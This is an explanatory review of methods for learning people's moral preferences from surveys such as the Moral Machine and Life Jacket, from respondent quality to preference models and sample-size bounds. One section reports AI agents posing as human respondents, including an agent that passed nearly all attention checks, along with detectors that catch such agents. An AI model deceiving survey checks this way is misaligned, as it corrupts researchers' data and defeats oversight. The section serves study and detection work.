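If a fifth of respondents click at random, every measured difference in the averages shrinks by a fifth, so a true gap of 49 points appears as about 39. The problem is worse for models of individual respondents, because a random clicker's model doesn't describe any real preferences, yet a vote among models would still count it.

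Bigman and Gray used attention checks to find such people. Their main study asked participants what day yesterday was and what they had eaten for breakfast, told them to set three sliders according to a rule, and asked whether the survey had been about a self-driving car or a human driver. Of about 3,000 participants, 647 failed at least one check. Another of their studies used only the question about yesterday and breakfast, and 16 of about 1,000 participants failed it. The measured share of bad respondents therefore depends heavily on how hard the checks are. Mohsin and colleagues list no attention check in their workflow. Awad and colleagues excluded answers that took more than thirty minutes, which were fewer than one in a thousand.

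Low pay gives people a reason to hurry, but higher pay does not guarantee careful answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $15 an hour, well above the Life Jacket rate, and still got very poor data from Mechanical Turk. They did not vary the rate, so their study can't isolate the effect of pay. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a trial that does vary pay, with about 3,000 participants, which runs until the end of December 2026. The Moral Machine paid nothing, so its visitors had no financial reason to rush, though some may have changed their answers to see how the summary changed. To check for this, Awad and colleagues used only each visitor's first completed session, before any summary appeared, and the direction and order of the preferences stayed the same.

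### Crowds, experts and the people affected

A researcher could also ask experts, or the people whom the decision would affect. There are signs that both would answer differently from a crowd. Germany's Ethics Commission, a body of experts, ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, while Moral Machine visitors strongly favoured the young. But the commission could reject the choice between young and old, which the Moral Machine did not let its visitors do. When Bigman and Gray gave non-experts the option of treating children and elderly people equally, about 80% chose it. So at least part of the gap between experts and the crowd seems to come from how the question was asked.

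The best evidence here on how affected people might answer comes from *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, which describes a virtual-reality experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues. Some participants experienced an imminent crash as a passenger and others watched it as a pedestrian. The passengers were less willing than the pedestrians to have the car drive off a cliff. An imagined stake changed the answers, so people with a real stake would probably answer differently too. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the early kidney-exchange study by Freedman and colleagues took its weights from 289 Mechanical Turk workers. Patients on a waiting list know far more about dialysis than most of those workers do, but they also have an interest in the result.

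### Answers written by language models

Both datasets predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so chatbots like it can't have supplied the answers. A researcher running the Life Jacket survey today couldn't rule that out.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can get into a survey. A person may ask a chatbot for help with some answers, or may give the survey's link to an AI agent, a program that fills in the whole form. An agent may also run its own account on a survey platform for months without human involvement, which is much harder to do.

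Survey respondents already seem to use chatbots often on some platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected respondents of using AI if they copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. In the five-minute version, this applied to 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, but 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also shared closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

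Researchers disagree more about how many survey respondents are complete AI agents. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent in 2025 that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials, according to an abstract reprinted by the DC Sociological Society. Rothschild and colleagues object that passing checks in a single survey doesn't show that an agent could go undetected on a platform that tracks its members over time. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Even those cases looked more like older scripted bots than chatbots. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers were much too large for agents to explain.

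Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific paid for this study and supplied the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the tool. One co-author of the reply to Westwood also works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The low figures for other platforms are plausible but need independent confirmation, whereas the warnings about Mechanical Turk come from both sides of this dispute and from Xu and Malkin.

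Chatbot answers could harm a moral survey more than random clicks, because they are coherent and would pull the results towards the chatbot's own preferences. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025) tested three language models, now several generations old, on 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas. The models' preferences differed from people's, and they changed sharply when the models were assigned a political identity. GPT-4o reversed its usual preference for high-status characters when told to be a progressive person, although real conservatives and progressives differ little on these dilemmas. Agents posing as varied respondents might therefore produce political disagreements that people don't have.

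Preventing AI-generated answers is difficult. Xu and Malkin suspected four of 50 Prolific respondents of using AI, and none of the 50 they had asked not to use it, but the difference may be chance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, adds that a warning might give people the idea. When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents still used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking respondents whether they are AI can help with agents, because several that Xu and Malkin tested identified themselves as AI and refused to continue.

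Detecting AI-written survey answers from their text works well only when the AI use is low-effort. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors by adding several kinds of AI answers to three surveys that people had completed before chatbots were common. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing detectors scored 0.78 to 0.93 on answers that a model wrote from the question alone. The best existing detector averaged only 0.61 against agents that imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey.

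Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. The agents skipped fewer questions than people did, wrote answers of more even length, rarely wrote very short ones, and stayed slightly closer to the question. Combining these four clues raised the average score to 0.75. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of humans, the method caught 27.7% of the agents. If 80 of 1,000 respondents were agents, the method would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag 46 people, so most of the respondents it removed would be human.

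These methods fit the Life Jacket survey badly. Rankings contain no text, so pasted or machine-written prose could appear only in the explanation at the end, and Wang and colleagues' method needs several written answers per person. A new version of the survey could ask for a one-line reason after every few scenarios and record how respondents type it. Researchers would still need to be careful about whom they remove, because people who write full, even, relevant answers are the most likely to be mistaken for a machine, and they may judge the passengers differently from other respondents.

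## Fitting a model to one person's choices

After the survey, a researcher fits a separate model to each respondent's few dozen comparisons. Fitting means searching a family of models for the one that best matches that person's answers. Most work on moral choices uses classifiers, utility models or lexicographic rules. These families make different assumptions about how a person's answers are related, so they can predict different choices about the same passengers.

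In the invented example below, three people on the plane need the jacket, and the form lists three features for each.

| Passenger | Age | Dependents | Survival gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 30 |

### Classifiers

A classifier uses the features of two passengers to predict which one the respondent prefers. Mohsin and colleagues tried decision trees, which apply a series of tests such as whether the first passenger is under 18, and neural networks with one or two hidden layers of adjustable units between input and output.

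Classifiers like these assume very little, so they can learn unusual patterns, but their predictions can also contradict each other. A tree might select the first passenger both when the input is (A, B) and when it is (B, A). It might also select B over A, A over C and C over B, which gives no ranking of the three.

Logistic regression avoids both problems if its input is the difference between the passengers. Subtracting A from B gives (−20, −2, 20), because B is 20 years younger, has two fewer dependents and gains 20 points more. The model multiplies each difference by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Swapping the passengers reverses every sign and therefore the prediction. Cycles can't occur either, because the total is the difference between two weighted sums, one for each passenger. This form of logistic regression is therefore also a utility model.

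### Scores with random error

A utility model scores each passenger separately and then compares the scores. Suppose the weights for one respondent are −0.03 per year of age, 0.4 per dependent and 0.02 per point of survival gain. The scores are then:

- A: −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.3
- B: −0.3 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.5
- C: −1.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 = −0.8

These weights imply a rate of exchange. One extra dependent makes up for about 13 years of age (0.4 ÷ 0.03).

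B has the highest score, but a real person with these priorities would not choose B over A every time. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

*P*(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(B) − *s*(A))))

Here *s* is the score. The difference is 0.2, so the probability is about 0.55. The difference between A and C is 1.1, so the probability of choosing A over C is 0.75. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

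Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead. In this model, a passenger's value to the respondent at any moment is the passenger's score plus a random error from a normal distribution with variance 1/2. The respondent picks whoever has the higher value. The difference between two such errors has variance 1, so the probability of choosing B over A is Φ(0.2), or about 0.58, where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*.

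The gap between 0.55 and 0.58 has little psychological significance. Bradley-Terry corresponds to a wider spread of errors, so the same weights give less decisive predictions. If a researcher fitted both models to the same answers, the Bradley-Terry weights would usually be somewhat more than 1.5 times as large, and the predictions would be nearly identical.

To find the weights, Noothigattu and colleagues look for those that make the respondent's actual answers most probable. Write β for the list of weights, *x* for the features of the chosen alternative and *z* for those of the rejected one. The quantity to maximise, called the log-likelihood, is a sum over all the respondent's comparisons:

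*L*(β) = Σ log Φ(β · (*x* − *z*))

The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the products. A constant term is unnecessary because adding the same amount to every score would not change the differences between scores.

Suppose the respondent chose B over A, A over C and B over C. The weights above give these answers probabilities of 0.58, 0.86 and 0.90, and their logarithms add up to about −0.79. With all weights at zero, every answer would have a probability of 0.5 and the total would be −2.08, so the weights fit the answers much better than guessing.

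The log-likelihood *L* is concave, which makes the best weights easy to find. The curve of log Φ(*t*) flattens as *t* increases, so it is concave in *t*. Since *t* is a weighted sum of differences, every term in *L* is also concave in the weights, and so is their sum. A program that keeps moving uphill therefore can't get stuck on a lower peak, a guarantee that neural networks lack. The concavity helped Noothigattu and colleagues fit 1.3 million separate models.

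The total may have no maximum, however. In the example, doubling all three weights raises it from −0.79 to −0.44, and further doubling keeps raising it towards zero. This happens whenever some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, which is common for people who answered few questions about many features. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights from the total.

### Whole rankings

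The Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly picking a favourite, extends Bradley-Terry to lists of any length. At each step, an alternative's chance is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for everyone still on the list. The probability of the ranking B, A, C is therefore:

*e*^0.5 / (*e*^0.5 + *e*^0.3 + *e*^−0.8) × *e*^0.3 / (*e*^0.3 + *e*^−0.8) ≈ 0.48 × 0.75 ≈ 0.36

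The next most likely ranking is A, B, C, with probability 0.31. Even the most likely ranking has a nearly two-in-three chance of being wrong, although the model gives C a low probability of being first.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe Plackett-Luce, too, as a model of scores with random errors. These errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which, unlike the normal distribution, is lopsided.

The model also assumes that the rest of the list doesn't affect the choice between two people. B is 1.22 times as likely as A to come first, whether or not C is on the plane. This principle is called Luce's choice axiom, and it isn't always plausible. When only A and B are on the list, A's chance of coming first is 0.45. If B's identical twin is added, the model lowers that chance to 0.29. But a respondent who first decides between "the parent" and "a child", and then between the twins, would still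 choose A 45% of the time.

### One feature at a time

A lexicographic rule orders the features by importance, gives each a preferred direction, and compares passengers on the first feature where they differ. It uses no weights or random errors. If age comes first and younger is better, the rule ranks the three passengers B, A, C. If dependents come first and more is better, it ranks them A, C, B.

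In a lexicographic rule, no advantage on a less important feature can make up for a disadvantage on a more important one. The dependents-first rule would give the jacket to A rather than B even if the jacket raised A's chance of survival by one point and B's by fifty.

The result depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides each feature. In Mohsin and colleagues' example, age has only three groups (child, middle-aged and old) and survival chances are grouped in ten-point bands. With exact ages, two random passengers would seldom be the same age, so an age-first rule would rarely use its second feature.

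A utility model can sometimes reproduce such a rule. Survival gains in the Life Jacket survey run from 1 to 50, so two passengers differ by at most 49 points. Weights of −50 per year and 1 per point therefore reproduce "younger first, then greater gain" exactly, as long as ages are whole numbers. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, note that such scores can exist when features take discrete values, but not when two or more features vary continuously. If age and gain were both continuous, each age would need its own interval of scores to rank the possible gains, and these intervals could not overlap. But there are uncountably many ages, and only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line.

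### Learning the order of features

A greedy algorithm builds a lexicographic rule one feature at a time, always adding the feature that looks best next. This example adds two passengers, D (age 50, no dependents, gain 45) and E (age 70, no dependents, gain 30), and a hypothetical respondent who makes the five choices below. The table shows which choices each feature predicts correctly on its own. For gain, it uses the direction that fits better, which here is the odd preference for a smaller gain.

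| Choice | More dependents | Younger | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | right | wrong | right |
| A over C | right | right | right |
| C over B | right | wrong | right |
| B over D | tie | right | right |
| D over E | tie | right | wrong |
| Share right, without ties | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

1. The algorithm puts dependents first, because that feature makes no mistakes.
2. It removes the three comparisons that dependents have settled.
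3. It recalculates the shares for B over D and D over E. "Younger" is now right on both and "smaller gain" on only one, so age comes second.
4. No comparisons remain, so it stops with the rule "more dependents first, then younger", which matches all five choices.

Unlike the greedy algorithm, take-the-best, a well-known model of quick human decisions, calculates the shares only once. It would put smaller gain second, because four out of five is more than three out of five, and would then get D and E wrong. Schmitt and Martignon (2006) prove in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that the greedy algorithm always finds a rule without mistakes if one exists, and that take-the-best sometimes fails to. The greedy algorithm succeeds because a feature that makes no mistakes on the remaining comparisons is always safe to add. It settles some of them correctly and leaves fewer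 for later features to get wrong.

Real respondents are inconsistent, so any choice of which feature to rank next may get some answers wrong. Suppose a respondent favours the young, people with dependents and people with more to gain. Given a choice between a younger passenger and one with dependents who are otherwise alike, the respondent picks the younger, so age must rank above dependents. A similar choice puts dependents above gain, and a third puts gain above age. No order fits all three answers, so the rule must get at least one wrong. With many features and many overlapping cycles like this one, giving up one answer may break several cycles at once, and the best answers to give up depend on the whole order.

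Schmitt and Martignon prove that deciding whether any order keeps the number of mistakes below a given limit is NP-complete. Counting the mistakes of a proposed order is easy, but a fast method for finding a good enough order would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other hard problems. Unless P = NP, which is an open question, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the best order, or even guarantee one whose number of mistakes is within a fixed multiple of the minimum.

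With seven features, a computer can try every rule for each respondent. There are 7! = 5,040 orders of the features and 2⁷ = 128 combinations of directions, which makes 645,120 rules. With the Moral Machine's 22 features, there would be about 5 × 10²⁷, too many to try.

Mohsin and colleagues ran both the exhaustive search and a randomised version of the greedy algorithm, called Lex Learning, which picks features with a probability proportional to their share of right answers. They ran Lex Learning repeatedly and kept the rule that fitted best. After each pick, their published procedure removes only the comparisons that the chosen feature gets right. The ones it gets wrong therefore still influence later picks, although no later feature can correct them. Even so, Lex Learning matched 78.2% of the answers it was trained on, compared with 79.8% for the best rule from the exhaustive search, a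 difference of only about half a comparison per person.

### Accuracy on the Life Jacket answers

Mohsin and colleagues compared five methods, fitting each one separately to every respondent.

| Method | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Learning | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.84 | 0.65 |
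| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Lex Learning used five-fold cross-validation, which splits each person's answers into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been tested. A model of one person therefore learns from about 24 comparisons and predicts about six.

More flexible methods have higher training accuracy, but the best and worst held-out scores differ by only three percentage points. A researcher who wants a readable model therefore loses very little held-out accuracy by choosing a lexicographic rule.

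Mohsin and colleagues hypothesized that people make these decisions lexicographically. They consider this possibly true because the best rule for each person matched 79.8% of that person's answers, far above the 50% of a random classifier. But 50% is the wrong benchmark, because each rule was chosen from 645,120 candidates after the answers were known.

If a respondent answered by coin toss, a rule fixed in advance would match at least 24 of the 30 answers (80%) about once in 1,400 tries. If the 645,120 rules were independent, more than 400 would do that well on average. The rules overlap heavily, since those that share a first feature agree on many comparisons, so luck contributes less than this calculation suggests. A fair benchmark would be the best rule's score on randomly shuffled answers, which would be above 50%. The drop to 62.2% in cross-validation suggests that much of the apparent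 fit was luck.

A good fit would not show how a person decides, because someone with the weights in the running example would most often rank the passengers B, A, C, as the age-first rule does. Logistic regression, which assumes that people trade features off, fitted the Life Jacket training answers about as well and the held-out answers slightly better.

Mohsin and colleagues also turned the importance scores that each respondent gave after the survey into an order of features, then tried every combination of directions. The resulting rules matched 65.2% of the answers. Mohsin and colleagues call this much worse than 79.8% and conclude that it is better to learn from choices than from stated importance. However, the 79.8% came from a search through all 645,120 rules, while the stated order left only 128 combinations of directions to fit. The stated order looks about as good as the learned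 rules when compared with the 62.2% they achieved on held-out answers. Its 65.2% is somewhat inflated because the directions were fitted to the same answers, but asking people what matters to them may be as informative as observing two dozen of their choices.

### When a rule may be broken

A plain lexicographic rule considers features in the same order in every case. In *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues study rules in which the order and the preferred values can depend on more important features. In their example, a shopper always prefers a laptop to a desktop, but wants a laptop to be yellow and a desktop to be black, and cares more about colour in laptops than in desktops. A Life Jacket respondent might look at survival gain when both passengers are children and at dependents when both are adults. This freedom makes overfitting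 easier. With seven yes-or-no features, conditional rules can fit every possible pattern of answers to some sets of 127 comparisons, while plain rules can do this for at most seven comparisons.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) also builds on conditional preferences, in a study of everyday judgments about jumping a queue. Each judgment is about whether one act is acceptable, so the label is a yes or no instead of a choice between alternatives. The paper starts with the CP-net (conditional preference network), an existing tool for diagramming statements such as "I prefer red wine to white if meat is served." In one example, John never lets anyone cut in at the airport, for security reasons. Elsewhere, he allows it when he is on time and refuses when he is late.

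A CP-net has no place for the thinking between the situation and the verdict. The researchers therefore proposed SEP-nets, named after their three kinds of variable:

- **Scenario variables** describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting in. Nobody has preferences over them.
- **Evaluation variables** are the person's estimates of the consequences, such as how much worse off the last person in the queue would be.
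- **Preference variables** hold the verdict, in this case whether cutting in is acceptable.

An arrow directly from the scenario to the verdict represents quick rule-following, as when John refuses at the airport without considering who would be harmed. A path through the evaluations represents slower reasoning about whether the case deserves an exception.

The researchers recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk to see which evaluations mattered, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person judged a subset of 25 scenarios about cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. In one, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon and wants another without waiting in line again. Respondents also rated how much better or worse off various people would be, on a scale from −50 to 50, and judged what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in.

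Acceptance varied by degrees across scenarios. If people had applied a simple rule such as "you may cut in unless you want what the queue is for", everyone would have allowed some cases and refused the others. Of all the ratings, the one most strongly linked to the verdict was how bad it would be if everyone cut in. The worse people expected that to be, the less often they accepted cutting in.

This result fits the idea that people reason about what everybody could agree to, but it doesn't prove that they reached their verdicts that way, because someone who already disapproves of an act may rate its consequences more harshly. The researchers partly guarded against this by asking half the respondents for ratings first and half for verdicts first, and found no significant difference in any scenario. But each group had about fifty people, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

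SEP-nets can also make predictions. Given a location, a reason and a person's ratings, one version predicts a yes or no from each rating and then takes the majority answer. In cross-validation on the queue data, SEP-nets did slightly better than standard methods such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. But someone must first supply the ratings. A machine deciding on its own whether to bend a rule would need to estimate the rated consequences itself, which is probably the harder part of the task.

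### Simplify first, then compare

Some participants in the kidney interviews simplified the facts before weighing them, for example by asking only whether a patient had any dependents. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* builds this into a utility model with two stages. First, an "editing rule" converts each feature into a contribution to the score. The rule might apply a threshold, flatten out at high values or give the feature no weight. The model then adds up the contributions and compares the totals, for instance with the Bradley-Terry formula.

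Suppose a respondent in the life jacket example adds 0.9 for anyone under 18, 0.8 for anyone with any number of dependents, and 0.02 per point of survival gain. The scores are now 1.2 for A, 1.7 for B and 1.4 for C. C has moved ahead of A because the difference between ages 30 and 60 no longer matters and one dependent counts as much as two. An editing rule can also depend on another feature. If this respondent considered survival gain only for passengers without dependents, A and C would tie at 0.8.

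The mathematical case for these models rests on five axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

1. **Complementarity.** The order of presentation makes no difference, so the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over A add up to 1.
2. **Weak transitivity.** The chance of choosing B over C can be worked out from the chances of B over A and A over C.
3. **Codomain span.** For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that it would beat with exactly that probability.
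4. **Noninteractive compositionality.** The effect of changing two features together can be worked out from the effects of changing each alone.
5. **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** The same holds as long as certain other features, called the context, stay fixed.

Bradley-Terry satisfies the second axiom because the odds multiply. In the original example with weights, the odds are 1.22 for B over A and 3.00 for A over C. Their product is 3.67, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79, the same as the formula gives directly for B over C.

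The first three axioms imply that each option has a single score and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum of contributions, one per feature. Replacing the fourth with the fifth lets those contributions depend on the context. If each contribution is also proportional to its feature, the score is a weighted sum like the one for A, B and C. Adding Luce's choice axiom makes the probability a logistic function of the difference in scores, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

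The researchers emphasise that each of their axioms is weaker than the classical assumptions about choice, but the first three together still require each person to have one consistent scale of value. Real people sometimes violate both complementarity and transitivity. The researchers accept this and say the axioms describe an ideal process, which may differ from what people do. The third axiom also can't hold exactly for a survey with a limited number of possible patients, such as the 81 in the smaller of the two kidney studies below, because a finite set can't produce every probability. The theorem therefore provides good motivation for the two-stage model but doesn't prove that the model suits these data.

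The researchers tested the model on kidney choices from 15 people in Study One, who gave an average of about 383 usable answers each, and 40 people in Study Two, who averaged about 330. Patients had four features in Study One and five in Study Two. They trained on 70% of each person's answers, tested on the rest, and repeated this with twenty random splits. The researchers also invented five decision-makers with known rules and generated 1,000 comparisons for each. The table gives the average held-out accuracy for some of the methods.

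| Model | Study One | Study Two | Invented decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural-network score | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The low figures in the last row are presumably due to the neural network that produced the scores, not to the Bradley-Terry formula. Logistic regression on feature differences uses the same formula, with a weighted sum as the score, and it did well in both studies.

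For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than logistic regression. One reason may be that most features in these studies had only three levels. A threshold then differs from a straight line only in whether the step from 0 to 1 counts for more than the step from 1 to 2, which leaves little room for a better prediction. The advantage was larger for the invented decision-makers, some of whom used thresholds. One of them gave one point each to the patient who would gain more life years, to anyone with dependents, and to anyone who had waited more than six years. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds, which the logistic model and the decision tree did not clearly reveal.

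The invented cases are a more convincing test of whether the model can identify a process, because the true process is known, whereas for a real participant the model can only suggest one. In the model fitted to participant P4's choices, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and the years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The model's accuracy was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression, a smaller difference than the variation between random splits of the data.

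## How many answers are needed

In the two kidney studies, people gave more than 300 usable answers each, and the best models predicted about 90% of the held-out ones. Life Jacket respondents made thirty comparisons each, and no model predicted more than 65%. Thirty answers may be too few to reveal one person's priorities, though the surveys also differ in other ways, such as the number of features. Learning theory offers one way to calculate how many would be enough.

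### A worst-case guarantee

Rossi has asked whether anyone could prove that a machine trained on data will do nothing morally wrong. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, reply that we don't hold humans to that standard, and settle for a weaker guarantee. Given enough examples, the machine will probably make few mistakes. The number of examples is

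*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| − ln δ) / ε

- *m* is the number of answers.
- *H* is the set of rules the researcher is willing to consider, called the hypothesis space, and |*H*| is how many there are.
- ε is the highest acceptable error rate on new questions.
- δ is the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails.

To prove the formula, we call a rule bad if it would get more than a share ε of all answers wrong. A bad rule matches one randomly chosen answer with probability below 1 − ε, and *m* such answers with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them matches all *m* answers is below |*H*|*e*^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

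There are 645,120 lexicographic rules over the seven Life Jacket features, so ln |*H*| is 13.38. With a 5% risk of failure, −ln δ is 3.00. For an error rate of 10%, the formula gives (13.38 + 3.00)/0.1, which rounds up to 164 answers. If a rule matches all 164, the researcher can be 95% confident that it will predict at least 90% of the respondent's other answers.

The formula uses the logarithm of |*H*|, so a much larger set of rules needs only moderately more answers. Shaw and colleagues point out that if a model has *d* weights with *k* possible values each, then ln|*H*| is *d* ln *k*, so the number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With ten values per weight, the formula gives 192 answers for seven features and 560 for the 23 in the Moral Machine data.

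The researcher has to restrict *H*. The Life Jacket survey allows nearly 20 million different passengers, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. If *H* contained every possible way of answering all those pairs, the formula would put the number of answers needed at about seven times the number of pairs. Shaw and colleagues make the same point with the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible truths. In their illustration, the right action depends on which of several hidden reference points is nearest. A neural network and a method that looks for such points both fitted every training example, but the network made more mistakes on other examples.

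### Noisy answers

The guarantee assumes that a rule in *H* produced every answer and that the questions were drawn independently at random from the same source as future questions. Real respondents don't meet the first condition, since even the best-fitting lexicographic rules matched only about 80% of the Life Jacket answers.

For noisy answers, the standard bound is

*m* ≥ ln(2|*H*|/δ) / (2ε²)

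With this many answers, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that every rule's accuracy on the sample is within ε of its true accuracy. For the same numbers as before, this is 17.07/0.02, or about 850 answers. The error ε is squared for the same reason as in an opinion poll, where halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

Even 850 answers can lead to picking the wrong rule. One rule might look ten points better than it is while the best rule looks ten points worse, so the apparent winner could be up to twenty points below the best. Reducing that gap to ten points would take about 3,400 answers.

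With the thirty Life Jacket comparisons, the noise-free formula gives an upper bound of 55% on the error rate, which is worse than a coin toss and so guarantees nothing useful. But both bounds are sufficient, not necessary, because they hold for any mix of questions and don't account for overlap among the 645,120 rules. Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer examples may be enough in practice. They also concede that collecting the examples and finding a suitable model may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

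### A simulated learning curve

A simulation better shows what happens in a typical case. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated twenty voters whose weights for ten features were scattered around a common average. For each voter, they generated noisy choices from the Thurstone-Mosteller model and fitted a model to them. They then used the Borda count to choose a winner from sets of five alternatives, and checked how often the fitted models gave the same winner as the true weights. Random guessing would match 20% of the time. They also varied the settings one at a time.

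| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

More voters help because errors in the individual models partly cancel out in the vote. For the same reason, these figures don't measure how well the models predict any one voter, and individual predictions could be considerably worse.

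The simulation is also optimistic in two ways. The fitted models have exactly the same form as the process that generated the answers, and we can't assume this of real people. With the published settings, the simulated voters also go against their own scores in only about one answer in fifteen.

The real Moral Machine data had 23 features and about 14 answers per voter, a less favourable combination than any in the table. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few to model individuals accurately. They contrast this with a food-donation project in which many stakeholders answered as many as 100 questions.

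### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

Each answer requires a voter's weights to score the chosen outcome higher than the rejected one. If the difference must be exactly 1 every time, 14 answers give 14 linear equations in 23 unknown weights. These equations usually have infinitely many solutions, whichever outcomes the voter chose. A set of weights can therefore fit all the answers perfectly even if the voter chose by tossing a coin.

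With a perfect fit, the log-likelihood has no maximum and the weights grow without limit. A program will stop at some arbitrary large values, and its model will predict almost every choice with near certainty. Some weights may not affect the fit at all. If a session includes no homeless characters, for example, the weight for "homeless" could take any value.

Subtracting a penalty for large weights, a method called regularisation, solves both problems. A common version maximises

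*L*(β) − λ Σ β*ⱼ*²

A larger λ pulls the weights more strongly towards zero. Using this penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing the answers, that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero (a prior).

For example, suppose a logistic model has a single weight *w*, for being the younger of two passengers, and a respondent picks the younger passenger in all three choices. Without a penalty, the fitted *w* is infinite and the predicted chance of the same choice a fourth time is 100%. With λ = 1/2, *w* is 0.88 and the predicted chance is 71%.

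Guessing that a person's weights are zero is safe but often inaccurate. If nearly everyone else in the survey strongly favours the young, this respondent probably does too, so 71% is too low.

### Learning from other people's answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, centre the prior on the group instead of on zero. Their model is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individuals and their group together. Each person's list of weights comes from a normal distribution:

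*wᵢ* ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵍ is the vector of the group's average weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The matrix Σᵍ describes how much people's weights differ on each feature and which weights tend to be correlated. For example, people who place a high value on infants may also place a high value on pregnant women, so a person's answer about infants is also evidence about how they value pregnant women. The model estimates *w*ᵍ, Σᵍ, and each person's weights together from everyone's answers.

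In the example of the younger passenger, suppose that the group's average weight is 2, with a variance of 1. The same three answers now give a weight of 2.28 and a 91% chance of choosing the younger passenger again. But a respondent who chose the *older* passenger three times would get a weight of 0.29, so the model would still predict the younger one next time, with a probability of 57%. Pooling reduces the influence of chance answers, but it also pulls people with unusual views towards the majority. The pull is weaker in groups whose members' views differ more, because the estimated variance is larger.

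Kim and colleagues also reduced the number of weights by replacing the separate characters with 18 abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor". A choice involving an elderly man then also provides information about elderly women.

To test the model, they took 10,000 Moral Machine visitors who had completed a session of 13 dilemmas. They sampled groups of 4 to 128 people, trained on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones:

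- one set of character weights for the whole group;
- one set of abstract weights for the whole group;
- separate abstract weights for each person, with no link between people.

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the group grew, although each person still supplied only eight answers. The separate individual models did not improve, since other people's answers have no effect on them. Kim and colleagues plot the gains but do not state their size in the text, so the direction is more reliable than any specific percentage-point estimate.

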